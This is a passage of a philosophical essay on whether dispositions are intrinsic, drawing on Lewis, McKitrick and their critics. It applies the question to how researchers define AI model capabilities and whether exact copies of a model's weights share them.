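Many dispositions need something else to act on, which may make them seem extrinsic. Martin stressed that dispositions often come in pairs. For example, salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and water is disposed to dissolve salt.

Lewis used himself and a coloured disc as an example. If the two came together, the disc would cause him to have a sensation of yellow. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect Lewis, that Lewis is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the two-part system of Lewis and the disc is disposed to respond when its parts meet. In ordinary cases it makes no difference which we say.

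A finkish partner does make a difference. Suppose that meeting the disc would alter Lewis's eyesight before he could see yellow. His disposition would be finkish, but the disc would not change, so it is puzzling why the disc's disposition never shows. Lewis's explanation is that the disc is disposed to affect him as he would be if he had kept his own disposition, but meeting the disc makes him lose it.

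He used this to answer a case that Saul Kripke had imagined, a shade called "killer yellow" that instantly kills anyone who sees it. Nobody could have a sensation of killer yellow, which looks like a problem for the theory that a thing's colour is its disposition to cause certain sensations. Lewis thought the shade could still have the disposition, because it is the viewers who change before they can respond.

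On this account, a disposition can exist without the partner it needs to manifest. The disc has its disposition even in a dark drawer. Lewis can also appeal to two-part systems in cases that seem to involve extrinsic dispositions. Willie and his brother, taken together, are disposed to harm bullies, and an exact duplicate of the pair would be too. A language model and its scaffold could likewise be partners, each with its own dispositions, and the two together could have a further one.

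### The exception for laws of nature

Lewis's principle covers only duplicates that are subject to the same laws of nature, because what causes what depends on the laws. Handfield points out that an egg is disposed to break partly because of its intrinsic properties and partly because of laws about how things with those properties respond to stress. If the laws could have been different, as Lewis thought, an egg exactly like an actual one could bounce in a world with other laws. Lewis insisted on this restriction, though he acknowledged that it was controversial and did not argue for it in the paper.

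The exception makes Lewis's 1997 claim weaker than the slogan "dispositions are intrinsic." He defended the view that dispositions are intrinsic once the laws are held fixed. The definition that Lewis and Langton later gave counts a property as intrinsic only if duplicates can never differ in it, even under different laws. Since the egg that breaks and the egg that bounces are duplicates, the disposition to break is extrinsic by that definition.

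Lewis let the laws, but not Willie's brother, contribute to a disposition. The two cases differ because the same laws apply to everything in a world, so they can never make two duplicate glasses on one shelf differ, whereas a sorcerer or a brother can protect one thing and not its duplicate. The distinction may still seem arbitrary, especially on Lewis's own account of laws, but the difference holds there too. As Handfield explains, Lewis thought that the laws are whatever follows from the best overall summary of all the contingent facts, the one with the best balance of simplicity and information. The laws that make a glass fragile therefore depend on the whole history of the universe, nearly all of which lies outside the glass, but they apply equally to any duplicate of that glass in the same universe.

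Dispositional essentialists do not need the exception for different laws, at least for the properties their view covers. They think these properties have certain powers by their very nature. Nothing could have a negative charge, for example, without being disposed to repel other negative charges. On their view, the laws that describe these powers could not have been different, so things with the same basic properties have the same basic powers in every possible world. This makes dispositions intrinsic in a stronger sense than Lewis wanted, and it depends on a theory of properties that he rejected. The disagreement makes no difference for two glasses in the actual world, or for two copies of the same weights, because the same laws apply to both.

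## Can a disposition depend on a thing's surroundings?

David Armstrong, Hugh Mellor, George Molnar and many other philosophers have agreed with Lewis that dispositions are intrinsic as long as the laws of nature stay the same. McKitrick argued against this view in her 1999 thesis and in a 2003 paper, *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions*. She accepts that two wine glasses from the same production line are equally fragile, but she argues that philosophers formed their view of all dispositions from a few examples, such as fragility and a drug's power to send people to sleep, and that other dispositions behave differently.

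### Four marks of a disposition

To avoid assuming her conclusion, McKitrick needs a way to recognize a disposition without first deciding whether it is intrinsic. She proposes four marks:

1. The property has a characteristic manifestation, such as breaking or dissolving.
2. There are circumstances that typically bring this event about, such as a blow.
3. A certain conditional is typically true of things with the property, such as "if someone dropped it, it would break".
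4. A phrase of the form "the disposition to do such-and-such" can refer to the property.

If a property has enough of these marks, there is good reason to think it is a disposition. The word "typically" allows for finks, so she can use the marks without accepting the simple conditional analysis.

### Showing a disposition and having one

Almost every disposition involves a thing's surroundings somehow, so McKitrick first distinguishes the circumstances in which a disposition manifests from those in which a thing possesses it. A sleeping pill puts someone to sleep only after they swallow it, but it has the power to do so while it is still in the bottle. Everybody agrees that the circumstances of manifestation are often outside the thing, and the dispute is only about whether the circumstances of possession can be too.

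A description can also mention outside things without making the property extrinsic. If Jennifer McKitrick's favourite property is roundness, the phrase "McKitrick's favourite property" mentions her, but a ball would be just as round if she had never existed. She says that such a phrase specifies the property relationally. Many disposition words work like this. On a planet where the animals live on cyanide, someone might say that cyanide is not poisonous there. It would still be poisonous to humans, even if no human ever went there, because the words "to humans" only specify which disposition is meant.

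So to show that some dispositions are extrinsic, she has to find one that a thing can gain or lose while the thing itself stays the same and the words for the disposition keep their meaning.

### Keys, scales and pockets

Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that his key had the power to open locks of a certain design and the power to open his front door. If the lock on the door were replaced, the key would no longer open the door, although the key itself would not have changed. McKitrick counts the power to open that door as a disposition because it has all four marks. The key after the replacement is a duplicate of the key before it but lacks the disposition, so the disposition is extrinsic.

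She takes her next case from Stephen Yablo. Suppose that weighing 120 pounds means being disposed to make a properly built scale read 120 pounds in the local gravitational field. A woman who weighs 120 pounds on Earth would make the same scale read about 20 on the Moon, even if her body had not changed. Her mass would stay the same, because mass is defined in the same way but with a field of fixed strength in place of the local one.

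Another example in the 2003 paper is water's power to dissolve the contents of somebody's pocket. Suppose the pocket holds a sugar lump on Monday, and the owner replaces it with a coin on Tuesday. Whether the water loses a disposition depends on how one reads "the contents of the pocket". On a rigid reading, the phrase refers to what is in the pocket at the time of speaking, here the sugar, even after it leaves the pocket. Water keeps this disposition on Tuesday, since it would still dissolve that lump. On a non-rigid reading, the phrase refers to whatever is in the pocket at each time, so water has the disposition on Monday and lacks it on Tuesday.

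"The local gravitational field" also has two readings. On the rigid reading, someone on Earth uses it to mean Earth's field, so the woman keeps her disposition when she goes to the Moon. On the non-rigid reading, it means the field wherever she is. McKitrick accepts that both readings are possible and thinks people use the non-rigid one when they call an astronaut weightless.

Bucknell (2015), in a doctoral thesis called *Dispositions*, objects to inferring that the key has two powers from two ways of picking out one power, one rigid and one non-rigid. The objection may be clearer by comparison with a red door, which has its owner's favourite colour until she comes to prefer blue. The door then no longer has her favourite colour, but its colour has not changed. In the same way, the key may have only the power to open locks of a certain design, and "the power to open the front door" may stop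 being a correct description of that power when the locksmith changes the lock.

The comparison doesn't quite fit, though. A visitor who is told "It opens the front door" learns what will happen if they turn the key, whereas one who is told "It has her favourite colour" doesn't learn what the door looks like. People use disposition words to convey the first kind of information.

### Vulnerability, visibility and recognizability

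Philosophers put together the phrases in these examples. McKitrick's other main cases use ordinary words.

Her example for vulnerability is a city protected by a missile-defence system outside its borders, which a foreign country owns and runs. If that country withdrew its protection, the city would become vulnerable to air attack, though nothing inside it had changed. She would also be more vulnerable walking through Central Park at night alone than with bodyguards. Lewis took the opposite view of Willie, who is dangerous to mess with because of his big brother. He attributed the disposition to the brother.

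Visibility can change in the same way. An astronomer who announces that Saturn will be visible tonight for the first time this year does not mean that Saturn has changed. In this sense, the objects in a room stop being visible when somebody turns off the light. People also distinguish "not visible" from "invisible". The top of the Eiffel Tower is not visible on some days, whereas electrons are invisible.

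Her example of recognizability is Bill Clinton, who was president when she wrote. In a possible world where he became a chicken farmer in Arkansas, he could have the same face and walk through Little Rock without anyone recognizing him.

She also mentions Egyptian hieroglyphs, which nobody could decipher for centuries until scholars learned to read them after the discovery of the Rosetta Stone in 1799. A tablet that lay untouched in a vault the whole time went from indecipherable to decipherable. (A prompting method that researchers discover after a model's release raises the same puzzle about the model's weights.) She admits that a precise conditional for "decipherable" is hard to state, but thinks this is true of most disposition words, including "shy" and "irritable".

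### Three objections and McKitrick's replies

In each case, someone who thinks that all dispositions are intrinsic can find a neighbouring disposition that the thing keeps.

| Thing | Disposition it can lose without changing | What changes around it | Disposition it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | To open this front door | A locksmith replaces the lock | To open locks of the old design |
| Woman | To make a scale read 120 pounds where she is | She goes to the Moon | To make a scale read 120 pounds in Earth's gravity |
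| Water | To dissolve whatever is in the pocket | The owner swaps sugar for a coin | To dissolve sugar |
| City | To suffer harm if attacked | An ally installs defences | To suffer harm if bombs land on it |
| Saturn | To be seen when someone looks up | Clouds arrive | To be seen by someone with a clear view |
| Clinton | To be recognized by the people around him | He moves among strangers | To be recognized by Americans of his time |

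One objection is that the dispositions in the second column are really those in the last column, specified relationally. Cyanide is poisonous to humans wherever it is, and Clinton would still be recognizable to Americans of the late twentieth century if he were sent to another century. McKitrick agrees that he has this property. But "recognizable" can also mean likely to be recognized by the people around one, and he would lose that property in a century where people didn't know him. She also rejects the suggestion that a person is recognizable if many people would recognize him in some possible society, because anyone's next-door neighbour would then be as recognizable as Clinton.

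Another objection is that the only real disposition in each case is the underlying intrinsic one, which the surroundings merely help or hinder. Molnar holds that the key's only relevant disposition is to open locks of a certain type. McKitrick grants that the key has this disposition but thinks it also has the disposition to open a particular door, and that most people care more about that one. If somebody altered her lock and key together so that they still matched, the key could no longer open locks of the old design, but this would not bother her because it would still open her door.

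The objector can say that the city's defences only mask its vulnerability, just as a fragile glass is still fragile when packed in protective material. McKitrick concedes that people sometimes use "vulnerable" this way, since they call newborn babies vulnerable however well protected they are. But she thinks nobody would call two cities equally vulnerable if only one had anti-aircraft defences. This evidence about how people use the word is relevant because the question is whether a property that people call vulnerability can be extrinsic.

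When the astronomer calls Saturn visible, the objector can take this to mean that Saturn has an intrinsic disposition to be seen in good conditions and that conditions are good tonight. McKitrick likes this analysis but sees no reason why a conjunction of a disposition and something else cannot itself be a disposition. For example, being both fragile and transparent seems to be a disposition, even if transparency alone is not.

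This reply seems to count too many properties as dispositions. Being fragile and in Paris has most of the four marks, since things with that property typically break when struck and a glass would lose it by leaving Paris, but few people would call it a disposition. She could answer that being in Paris makes no difference to whether the glass would break, while good light does make a difference to whether anyone would see an object. Requiring such a difference seems right, and all her main cases meet the requirement, but it goes beyond the four marks.

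The remaining objection is that McKitrick's properties are not natural. A red cape might be disposed to provoke the nearest animal when that animal is a bull but not when it is a rabbit, which sounds like wordplay. McKitrick replies that it is controversial whether even ordinary dispositions are natural, and she asks what standard would count provoking bulls as natural but not provoking the nearest animal. A critic might require things with the same natural disposition to share a structure, as keys that open one design of lock do, but this would also exclude fragility, because fragile things differ in structure.

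### Armstrong's argument that dispositions are intrinsic

Armstrong supported his intuition with an argument. He reasoned that three things contribute when a glass shatters: the blow, the circumstances (nobody has packed the glass in protective material) and the glass's brittleness. He thought the blow and the circumstances were the only relational properties that affect whether the glass breaks. Since a brittle glass is still brittle when nobody strikes it and when it is packed, he concluded that its brittleness must depend on what it is like in itself.

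In 1977, A. D. Smith replied with the example of a sturdy wooden block that astronauts take to Neptune. The block does not change during the trip, but it shatters when an astronaut knocks it to the ground there. Smith thought the block had become fragile just by changing location. McKitrick rejects this reply, arguing that a full description of a disposition's circumstances includes background conditions such as temperature and gravity. "Fragile" therefore refers to one disposition on Earth and another on Neptune, and the block was disposed to shatter on Neptune before it left Earth.

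Her own criticism is that Armstrong showed only that some changes in a glass's surroundings leave it brittle. Other changes might still affect its brittleness, and one example about glass would not show that every disposition is independent of a thing's surroundings. The reasoning fails for the city, which becomes vulnerable when its defences are removed even though only its surroundings have changed.

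However, an opponent can use her answer to Smith against her, by saying that the city too was disposed all along to suffer harm in an attack without defences. She can reply that when the defences go, the city gains another disposition, to suffer harm in whatever conditions surround it. But then the block also gained a disposition on Neptune, to shatter in whatever conditions surround it. So it seems that she should either accept a version of Smith's example or explain why "vulnerable" has a non-rigid use and "fragile" does not. The likely explanation is that people happen to use the two words differently.

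### Park's rival definition

Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, drops the four marks. On his definition, a thing has a disposition if and only if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another object in a certain manner. He takes an interaction to change both objects. When a hammer strikes a glass, the glass breaks and the hammer gets tiny scratches.

This definition excludes Saturn's visibility, because seeing Saturn changes the astronomer but not Saturn. Park concludes that "Saturn is visible" only looks like a statement about a disposition, and really implies that other people in similar conditions would see Saturn too. But the definition seems to exclude a good deal else, such as a coloured disc's tendency to cause a sensation of yellow. Lewis treated that tendency as an ordinary disposition, though the disc does not change when someone looks at it.

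Park says that the key keeps its disposition to open the front door after the locksmith's visit, because it would open the door if someone put the old lock back. But any key would open any door if someone fitted the door with a matching lock. By this reasoning, a key to a garden shed is disposed to open Shoemaker's front door. Park could avoid this result by requiring the old lock. The disposition would then be a disposition to open locks of that design, and McKitrick already agrees that the key has it.

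He also accuses her of contradicting herself, because she accepts that a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, yet denies that the key keeps its disposition when it cannot open the door. But the unbroken glass would break if someone struck it now, while turning the key now would not open the door unless someone changed the door first.

Park does not discuss weight, because he thinks his treatment of the key also applies to it. But the treatment gives a worse result for weight. A woman on the Moon would make a scale read 120 pounds if gravity there were as strong as Earth's, and 300 if it were stronger still, so on Park's treatment she would have every weight at once.

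His remark about the city has a similar problem. He infers that the city is vulnerable now from the fact that it would be vulnerable if someone destroyed the defence system. But this would also be true of a city that the defences had made invulnerable.

Park's appeal to explanation is stronger. He argues that the key opens the door because of its shape and hardness, which stay the same when the lock is replaced. An extrinsic disposition adds nothing to this explanation, so philosophers should do without it by Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not posit more than one needs. Park overstates his case when he claims that McKitrick regards extrinsic dispositions as causally inert. In the passage he quotes, she only points out that one standard defence of their causal power is unavailable, and she argues in her thesis that dispositions can be causes. Still, once someone knows the shapes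 of the key and the lock, it is hard to see what the power to open this particular door would add to the explanation.

Contessa (2010), in the abstract of *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?*, offers a way to accept this point and keep extrinsic dispositions. He distinguishes the thesis that all dispositions are intrinsic from the thesis that all their causal bases are, and thinks that extrinsic dispositions refute the first but not necessarily the second. In the key's case, the causal basis is its shape, which is intrinsic, but whether the key has the disposition to open a particular door depends partly on that door's lock. So Park can be right that the key opens the door because of its shape and wrong to infer that the disposition is intrinsic. Bucknell goes further and argues that extrinsic dispositions, if there are any, reduce to the intrinsic properties of the things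 that have them. Taken literally, this is too strong, because intrinsic duplicates of the key could then not differ in whether they have the disposition.

Park's last argument is about a glass alone in the universe. The glass is surely fragile, since it is just like an actual one, but he thinks it fails McKitrick's test because its universe contains no circumstances in which it could break. But her marks concern what would typically bring about the breaking, and she states that the breaking need not occur. The example also does not help Park with McKitrick's own cases, since it is far from obvious that a key alone in the universe is disposed to open Shoemaker's front door.

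### What each side has to accept

McKitrick has since broadened her view. In her 2018 book *Dispositional Pluralism*, she holds that dispositions are abundant and diverse, from a hero's courage to an electron's charge. She concludes that the evidence for extrinsic dispositions is comparable to that for intrinsic ones, and that the potentiality of an embryo or a patient is best understood as extrinsic, presumably because whether a patient could recover, for example, depends partly on the care available.

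The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says McKitrick's original examples are hard to dismiss and treats the thesis that all dispositions are intrinsic as false. It adds that, according to Choi, Lewis's support for Martin's counterexamples to the simple conditional analysis then fails. But the support may not fail entirely, because the story of the sorcerer's glass requires only that duplicates be equally *fragile*, which McKitrick does not doubt. Lewis could no longer derive this from a principle about all dispositions, though, and would have to rely on judgements about fragility itself.

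Those who think all dispositions are intrinsic can redescribe every one of her cases, but they then have to accept that everyday remarks about what is vulnerable, visible or recognizable often do not attribute dispositions at all. The redescribed property is also often not the one people care about. A householder wants a key that opens her door, and the residents of a city want to know whether an attack would hurt them. Sometimes the redescribed property does matter. For example, a government deciding whether the city could manage without its ally needs to know what bombs would do to an undefended city.

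Those who accept extrinsic dispositions have to say that a key can lose its disposition to open a door when a locksmith a thousand miles away changes the lock, without any real change in the key. They also have to accept a huge number of dispositions, one for each way of describing the surroundings, most of them uninteresting. And they cannot assume that a thing will keep its dispositions when someone moves it.

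McKitrick allows that the disagreement may be merely verbal. Someone could grant that the properties she describes have manifestations, circumstances and associated conditionals, and refuse only to call them dispositions. But the choice of word matters when people infer that, because a property is a disposition, an exact duplicate of the object in different surroundings must have it too.

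## How have researchers defined a model's capability?

Whether two copies of the same weights must have the same capabilities depends partly on what a capability is, and AI researchers disagree about that. Voudouris (2026) complains that people use "capability" interchangeably with "skill" and "competence" and routinely confuse capabilities with benchmark scores. The most careful definition so far is Harding and Sharadin's. Roughly, a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This is related to the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, with trying as the stimulus.

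### Why reliable success is not enough

Harding and Sharadin begin with a crude test, in which an evaluator asks a model one question and credits it with the capability if it answers correctly. One correct answer may be luck, so the evaluator needs to ask a range of questions. A model may also fail because the conditions are bad, as a person might misjudge vases in a dim room, so the evaluator needs to vary the conditions too. This leads to the proposal that a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin think most AI practitioners already have something like this in mind.

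But a model can reliably do X by coincidence. Kevin might classify every vase correctly because he has memorised the answers. Or he might be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be worn. Similarly, if we prompt a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then ask it for the sum of 23 and 34, its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

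This happens in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Much of its success came from rules of thumb, such as treating a conclusion as valid if it shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples they wrote so that these rules gave the wrong answer. Another team found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset meant to test reasoning about cause and effect.

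### What it means for a model to "try"

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a condition. A model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the questions when its output is "best explained by its being directed at" X. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience, but take no position on whether a model really tries to do anything.

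They judge an explanation by how well it predicts what would happen if things were different, which gives a two-part test. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 in the question should change the output, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The prompt that demands 57 fails the first part because the output would stay 57. A prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second because the output may change even though the sum has not. An output can pass both parts and still be wrong, so a model can try to add and fail.

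The evaluation then has these steps:

1. Choose what will count as doing X, and generate many questions.
2. Run the questions through the model under several sets of background conditions.
3. Apply the test for trying to each output, and discard the outputs that fail it.
4. Credit the model with the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on what is left.

Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions and answers 57 of the other 60 correctly. A benchmark would record 57%, but on this method the model succeeds 95% of the time when it tries. The choice in step 1 matters. For instance, testing Kevin on Yuan vases is informative only if telling real ones from forgeries is similar enough to doing so with Ming vases. What counts as reliable also depends on the capability, since a developer may worry if a model produces hate speech even once.

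Harding and Sharadin admit that their test for trying cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. The second part of the test also needs irrelevant changes to the input, and some tasks, such as translation, allow almost none. Since outputs never fully determine what best explains them, evaluators may have to look inside the network. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are sceptical about relying on this. They argue that methods for matching a network's internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to give researchers the results they need.

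A more basic objection is that models are the wrong kind of thing to have abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only agents have abilities, while objects have dispositions and affordances (uses they make possible, as a glass makes drinking possible). Harding and Sharadin assume that current models are not agents, but they point out that people already say a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. Someone who reserves "ability" for agents could still accept their definition as an account of one kind of disposition.

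### Where the model ends

Since Harding and Sharadin count only the weights and architecture as the model, they treat the tokenizer, the sampling procedure, the prompt, any content filters and the rest of the scaffold as background conditions. They think this is largely a matter of convention, and they choose the convention that best fits how evaluators work. Harding and Sharadin think it makes sense to treat a feature of the scaffold as part of the model if evaluators keep it fixed in every evaluation.

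Under this rule, Harding and Sharadin exclude the tokenizer from the model because evaluators vary it. Although developers train a model with one particular tokenizer, researchers sometimes change it. One group found that a different way of splitting the input into tokens significantly improved language models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles.

Oddly, the rule makes the model's boundary depend on what evaluators do. If a company never let anyone test a model without its content filter, the filter would be part of the model until one researcher got access without the filter. Harding and Sharadin also say the rule implies that an especially complex scaffold, such as one that chains many model calls, creates a new model. That does not seem to follow, since the rule is about whether a feature stays fixed, and evaluators can vary a complex scaffold as easily as a simple one.

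Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that suitable background conditions exist. If a calculator can be one of those conditions, any model that can pass numbers to a calculator seems to count as able to do long division. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to say that connecting the calculator makes a new model, but a calculator is hardly a complex scaffold.

They treat fine-tuning as producing a second model, not as a background condition, because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. They still accept fine-tuning as indirect evidence of what the original model could do, provided it takes very little computation compared with the original training, and they suggest that the amount needed might measure how hard the capability is to elicit. Being able to gain a capability through fine-tuning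 therefore does not amount to having it, but evaluators may use light fine-tuning as a shortcut when searching for the right prompt would take too long.

Under this definition, two copies of the same weights must have the same capabilities, as long as the evaluator uses the same questions and standard of success for both. A copy has a capability if there are conditions in which the weights would succeed, even if the copy is not in those conditions. All possible conditions have to count, though. If only the prompts and tools that people have at a given place and time counted, one copy could have a capability that the other lacked.

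Harding and Sharadin also recognise "deployment-specific" abilities, which can differ between copies of the same model. An auctioneer who only handles vases that Kevin has already seen could employ him to detect forgeries, although Kevin has no general ability to detect them. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a fixed list of questions can answer customers who only ask those questions. A copy deployed where people ask new questions lacks this ability.

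### A model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin give the most serious counterexample to their own definition. They imagine safety training that works perfectly, so that no prompt would get a model to try to produce hate speech. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so the definition seems to imply that it still has the ability. They are not sure that this conditional is clearly true or false, because they use "trying" in a minimal sense.

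The evaluation procedure is also hard to apply to a model that never tries to exercise a capability, because the evaluator has no outputs to judge. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about a capability that a model tries to exercise only on a narrow range of questions, but they don't say what to conclude when it never tries.

Philosophers already knew of similar counterexamples involving people who would succeed if they tried but cannot try. Mandelkern and colleagues responded by requiring that some action be practically available to the person, such that if they tried to do that action, they would typically do X. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt this amendment. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. A model that never produced hate speech would then lack the ability to produce it.

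The amendment gives the right answer in this case, but it weakens the distinction between capability and propensity. It would make a model's capabilities depend partly on how likely the model is to do certain things, and asking what the model would do *if it tried* was meant to set that likelihood aside.

### Performance over a stated set of inputs

Anwar and colleagues suggest defining a capability without mentioning trying. In their first proposal, a model has capability *g* over domain *A* if the function it computes closely approximates *g* for every input in *A*. If *g* is addition, for example, *A* might include all whole numbers but not fractions. This resembles a benchmark score but covers every input in the domain, including untested ones. Researchers would need mathematical arguments to extend results from a sample to the whole domain, such as a proof that the model's output cannot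 change much between nearby inputs.

On this definition, copies of the same weights must have the same capabilities, because they compute the same function. Nobody has to decide which prompt is the fair one. The invented model's 20% and 60% are its levels of performance on two sets of inputs. One drawback is that, as on the relational view, the claim that the model can find security flaws is incomplete, and here the missing part is the domain. The definition also allows a domain in which every prompt contains the answer.

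Several papers from 2026 make the conditions part of the definition in other ways. *The Master Key Hypothesis* averages a model's performance over a range of questions and prompts, and counts a capability as present if the average is well above a baseline and stays there after small changes in wording. The invented model would score 40% if the plain question and the worked examples were equally common. Harding and Sharadin would use the 60%, since they look for the conditions under which each model does best, even when comparing models that need different prompts. An average seems more useful for predicting how well ordinary users will do, and the best case for judging what a determined user could achieve.

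*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. Under this definition, a single wrong answer is only an observation, since it might come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the model's output. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability more simply as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, which it regards as clearly observable. This definition is easy to apply, but it makes it hard to say that an evaluation *underestimated* a model, because a different protocol would measure a different capability.

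*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model's capability by the probability that the model, with its current parameters, solves a task within a limited computation budget. If this probability is practically zero, the task is impossible for the model. If it is above a chosen threshold, the model can reliably solve the task. Tasks in between are ones the model might solve by a lucky guess. If the budget is a fixed amount, two copies of a model must have the same capabilities. If the budget is instead the computation available to each copy's owner, a copy in a data centre could have capabilities that a copy on a laptop lacks.

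### A function inside the network

Anwar and colleagues' second proposal is to look for the capability inside the model. Researchers can sometimes identify a "circuit", a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. On this proposal, a model can add if it contains any circuit that can add, even if that circuit is never active when the model runs.

This is the most strongly intrinsic of the definitions. Copies of the same weights contain the same circuits, whatever the prompts or surrounding software, so they must have the same capabilities. It also separates having a capability from showing it more sharply than Harding and Sharadin's definition does. If no input would ever activate a model's adding circuit, the model can add under this definition but not under theirs. Anwar and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an inactive circuit might become active after fine-tuning,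 and a developer who knew that no such circuit existed could give a stronger assurance of safety.

However, finding circuits in a large model is difficult, and showing that none exists is presumably harder. The definition also needs some limit on what counts as a circuit. A large network has so many parts that some may happen to compute addition without affecting what the model does. If those count, the model may have capabilities that nobody would think worth attributing to it.

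### A trait that predicts success

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people, since nobody can observe mathematical ability directly. They treat it as a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that they infer from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues apply this idea to AI, and define a capability as a latent property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. The standard formula is

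P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the task separates those who can do it from those who cannot. If a is 1 and θ is 3, the chance of success is about 88% on a task of difficulty 1, 50% on a task of difficulty 3 and 12% on a task of difficulty 5. So on this approach, a capability is a matter of degree, and the question "Can it do X?" becomes "How hard a version of X can it usually do?"

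The traditional method estimates ability and difficulty together from the results of many test-takers. Anwar and colleagues suggest a related method, which extracts the factors that best explain why some models do better than others, though they warn that these factors may not correspond to anything people would recognise as a capability. Both methods have a drawback, since their results depend on which other models are in the sample. Adding a new model to the comparison could change another model's estimated level, which would be a mere Cambridge change, like Xanthippe becoming a widow when Socrates died.

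Newer methods avoid this by rating the tasks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, a system that scores each task on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. Researchers can then use a model's successes and failures on the scored tasks to build a profile of its abilities and predict how it will do on new tasks.

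Two copies of the same weights must have the same profile if they run with the same prompts, settings and tools, because their chance of success on every task is then the same. But these methods measure whatever takes the test, which may be a whole system. Copies in different systems can then have different profiles, and the formula doesn't show how much of θ comes from the weights. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) goes further and attributes the disposition to perform tasks to an agent in its context.

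### Separating capability from propensity

The latent-trait approach helps distinguish capabilities from propensities by giving each a different formula. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model a propensity by multiplying two curves like the one above. One rises as the propensity passes a lower limit, and the other falls as it passes an upper limit, so success is most likely between the two limits. The formula for capabilities is the special case in which the upper limit is infinite, so the second curve has no effect and more of a capability never makes success less likely.

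In one of their examples, a model prefers red things to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. In both cases the model may be able to compare the two sums.

To see whether they could measure such preferences, they gave twelve language models easy multiple-choice questions about colour, risk, sociability and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They ran each model without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and with seven system prompts that ranged from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other. The correlation between the push and the measured propensity was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity, but it was lower for some,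 such as GPT-4o on sociability (0.60).

They then tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, a predictor that used propensities as well as the capabilities each question required usually did slightly better than one that used only the capabilities. On six existing tests not designed with propensities in mind, the gain was statistically significant but small (0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when the predictor had not been trained on the test. There was no clear gain on new questions from tests it had been trained on.

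The weights did not change during these experiments, so two copies with different system prompts can have different measured propensities. A system prompt can also lower a model's score without making it less capable, for instance by making it so cautious that it withholds correct answers. An evaluator who used only the first formula would record a lower θ for the cautious copy and conclude that it was less capable than the other.

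## Do exact copies of a model's weights share all their capabilities?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can soon have exact copies. One copy may sit unused on a backup disk while another runs in a data centre with access to a web browser and a programming environment. On the intrinsic view, both copies have the same capabilities. The duplication test is the obvious way to check this, but applying it requires first deciding what counts as a copy.

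### File, running program and function

"A copy of the weights" can mean a file on a disk, the same numbers in the memory of a machine running them, or the mathematical function that the numbers and the architecture define.

A stored weight file cannot answer a prompt until a program loads it and carries out the architecture's operations. The bytes alone do not even determine the values of the weights. For example, BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit number formats, but the pattern 0011111110000000 means 1 in BF16 and 1.875 in FP16, so a program that mistook one format for the other would load different weights from the same file.

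Two identical weight files define the same function, so the copies trivially share whatever capabilities the function has. But a function isn't located anywhere, and no text comes out until a machine computes it.

Some researchers in applied ontology, who design standard categories for organising data, hold that only material things have capabilities. *Capabilities*, by Merrell, Limbaugh and colleagues, uses Basic Formal Ontology, an international standard that separates material things from patterns that people can copy. The many printed copies of *Moby Dick*, for instance, all carry the same item of information. On the paper's account, a capability is what a thing can do because of what it is made of, so algorithms have none. A later paper, *Capabilities: An Ontology* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024), reaches the same conclusion about software. It treats talk of algorithms having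 capabilities as shorthand for what hardware and software can do together when a machine runs the algorithm.

Weights are also a pattern that can be copied, so by the same reasoning, "these weights can find security flaws" is short for "a machine running these weights can find security flaws". The shorthand is harmless if every machine that runs the weights can find them, but if only some can, it leaves out which ones.

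The ontology doesn't settle whether capabilities are intrinsic, because it makes them intrinsic by definition. In the ontology, a thing can gain or lose a disposition only by changing physically. A potential that a thing can gain or lose without a physical change is called a "role", as when a lecturer gains tenure because somebody signs a document. McKitrick's key would therefore have only a role of opening the front door, since replacing the lock would remove that potential without physically changing the key.

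Beverley and colleagues define a capability as a disposition whose exercise some organism has, or once had, an interest in. This makes capabilities partly extrinsic, because a disposition can become a capability without any change in the thing itself. They accept this, and say that the disposition gains a relation to whoever has the interest, which sounds like one of Geach's mere Cambridge changes. One of two physically identical machines could therefore have a capability that the other lacked, if no organism had ever had an interest in what the second machine did.

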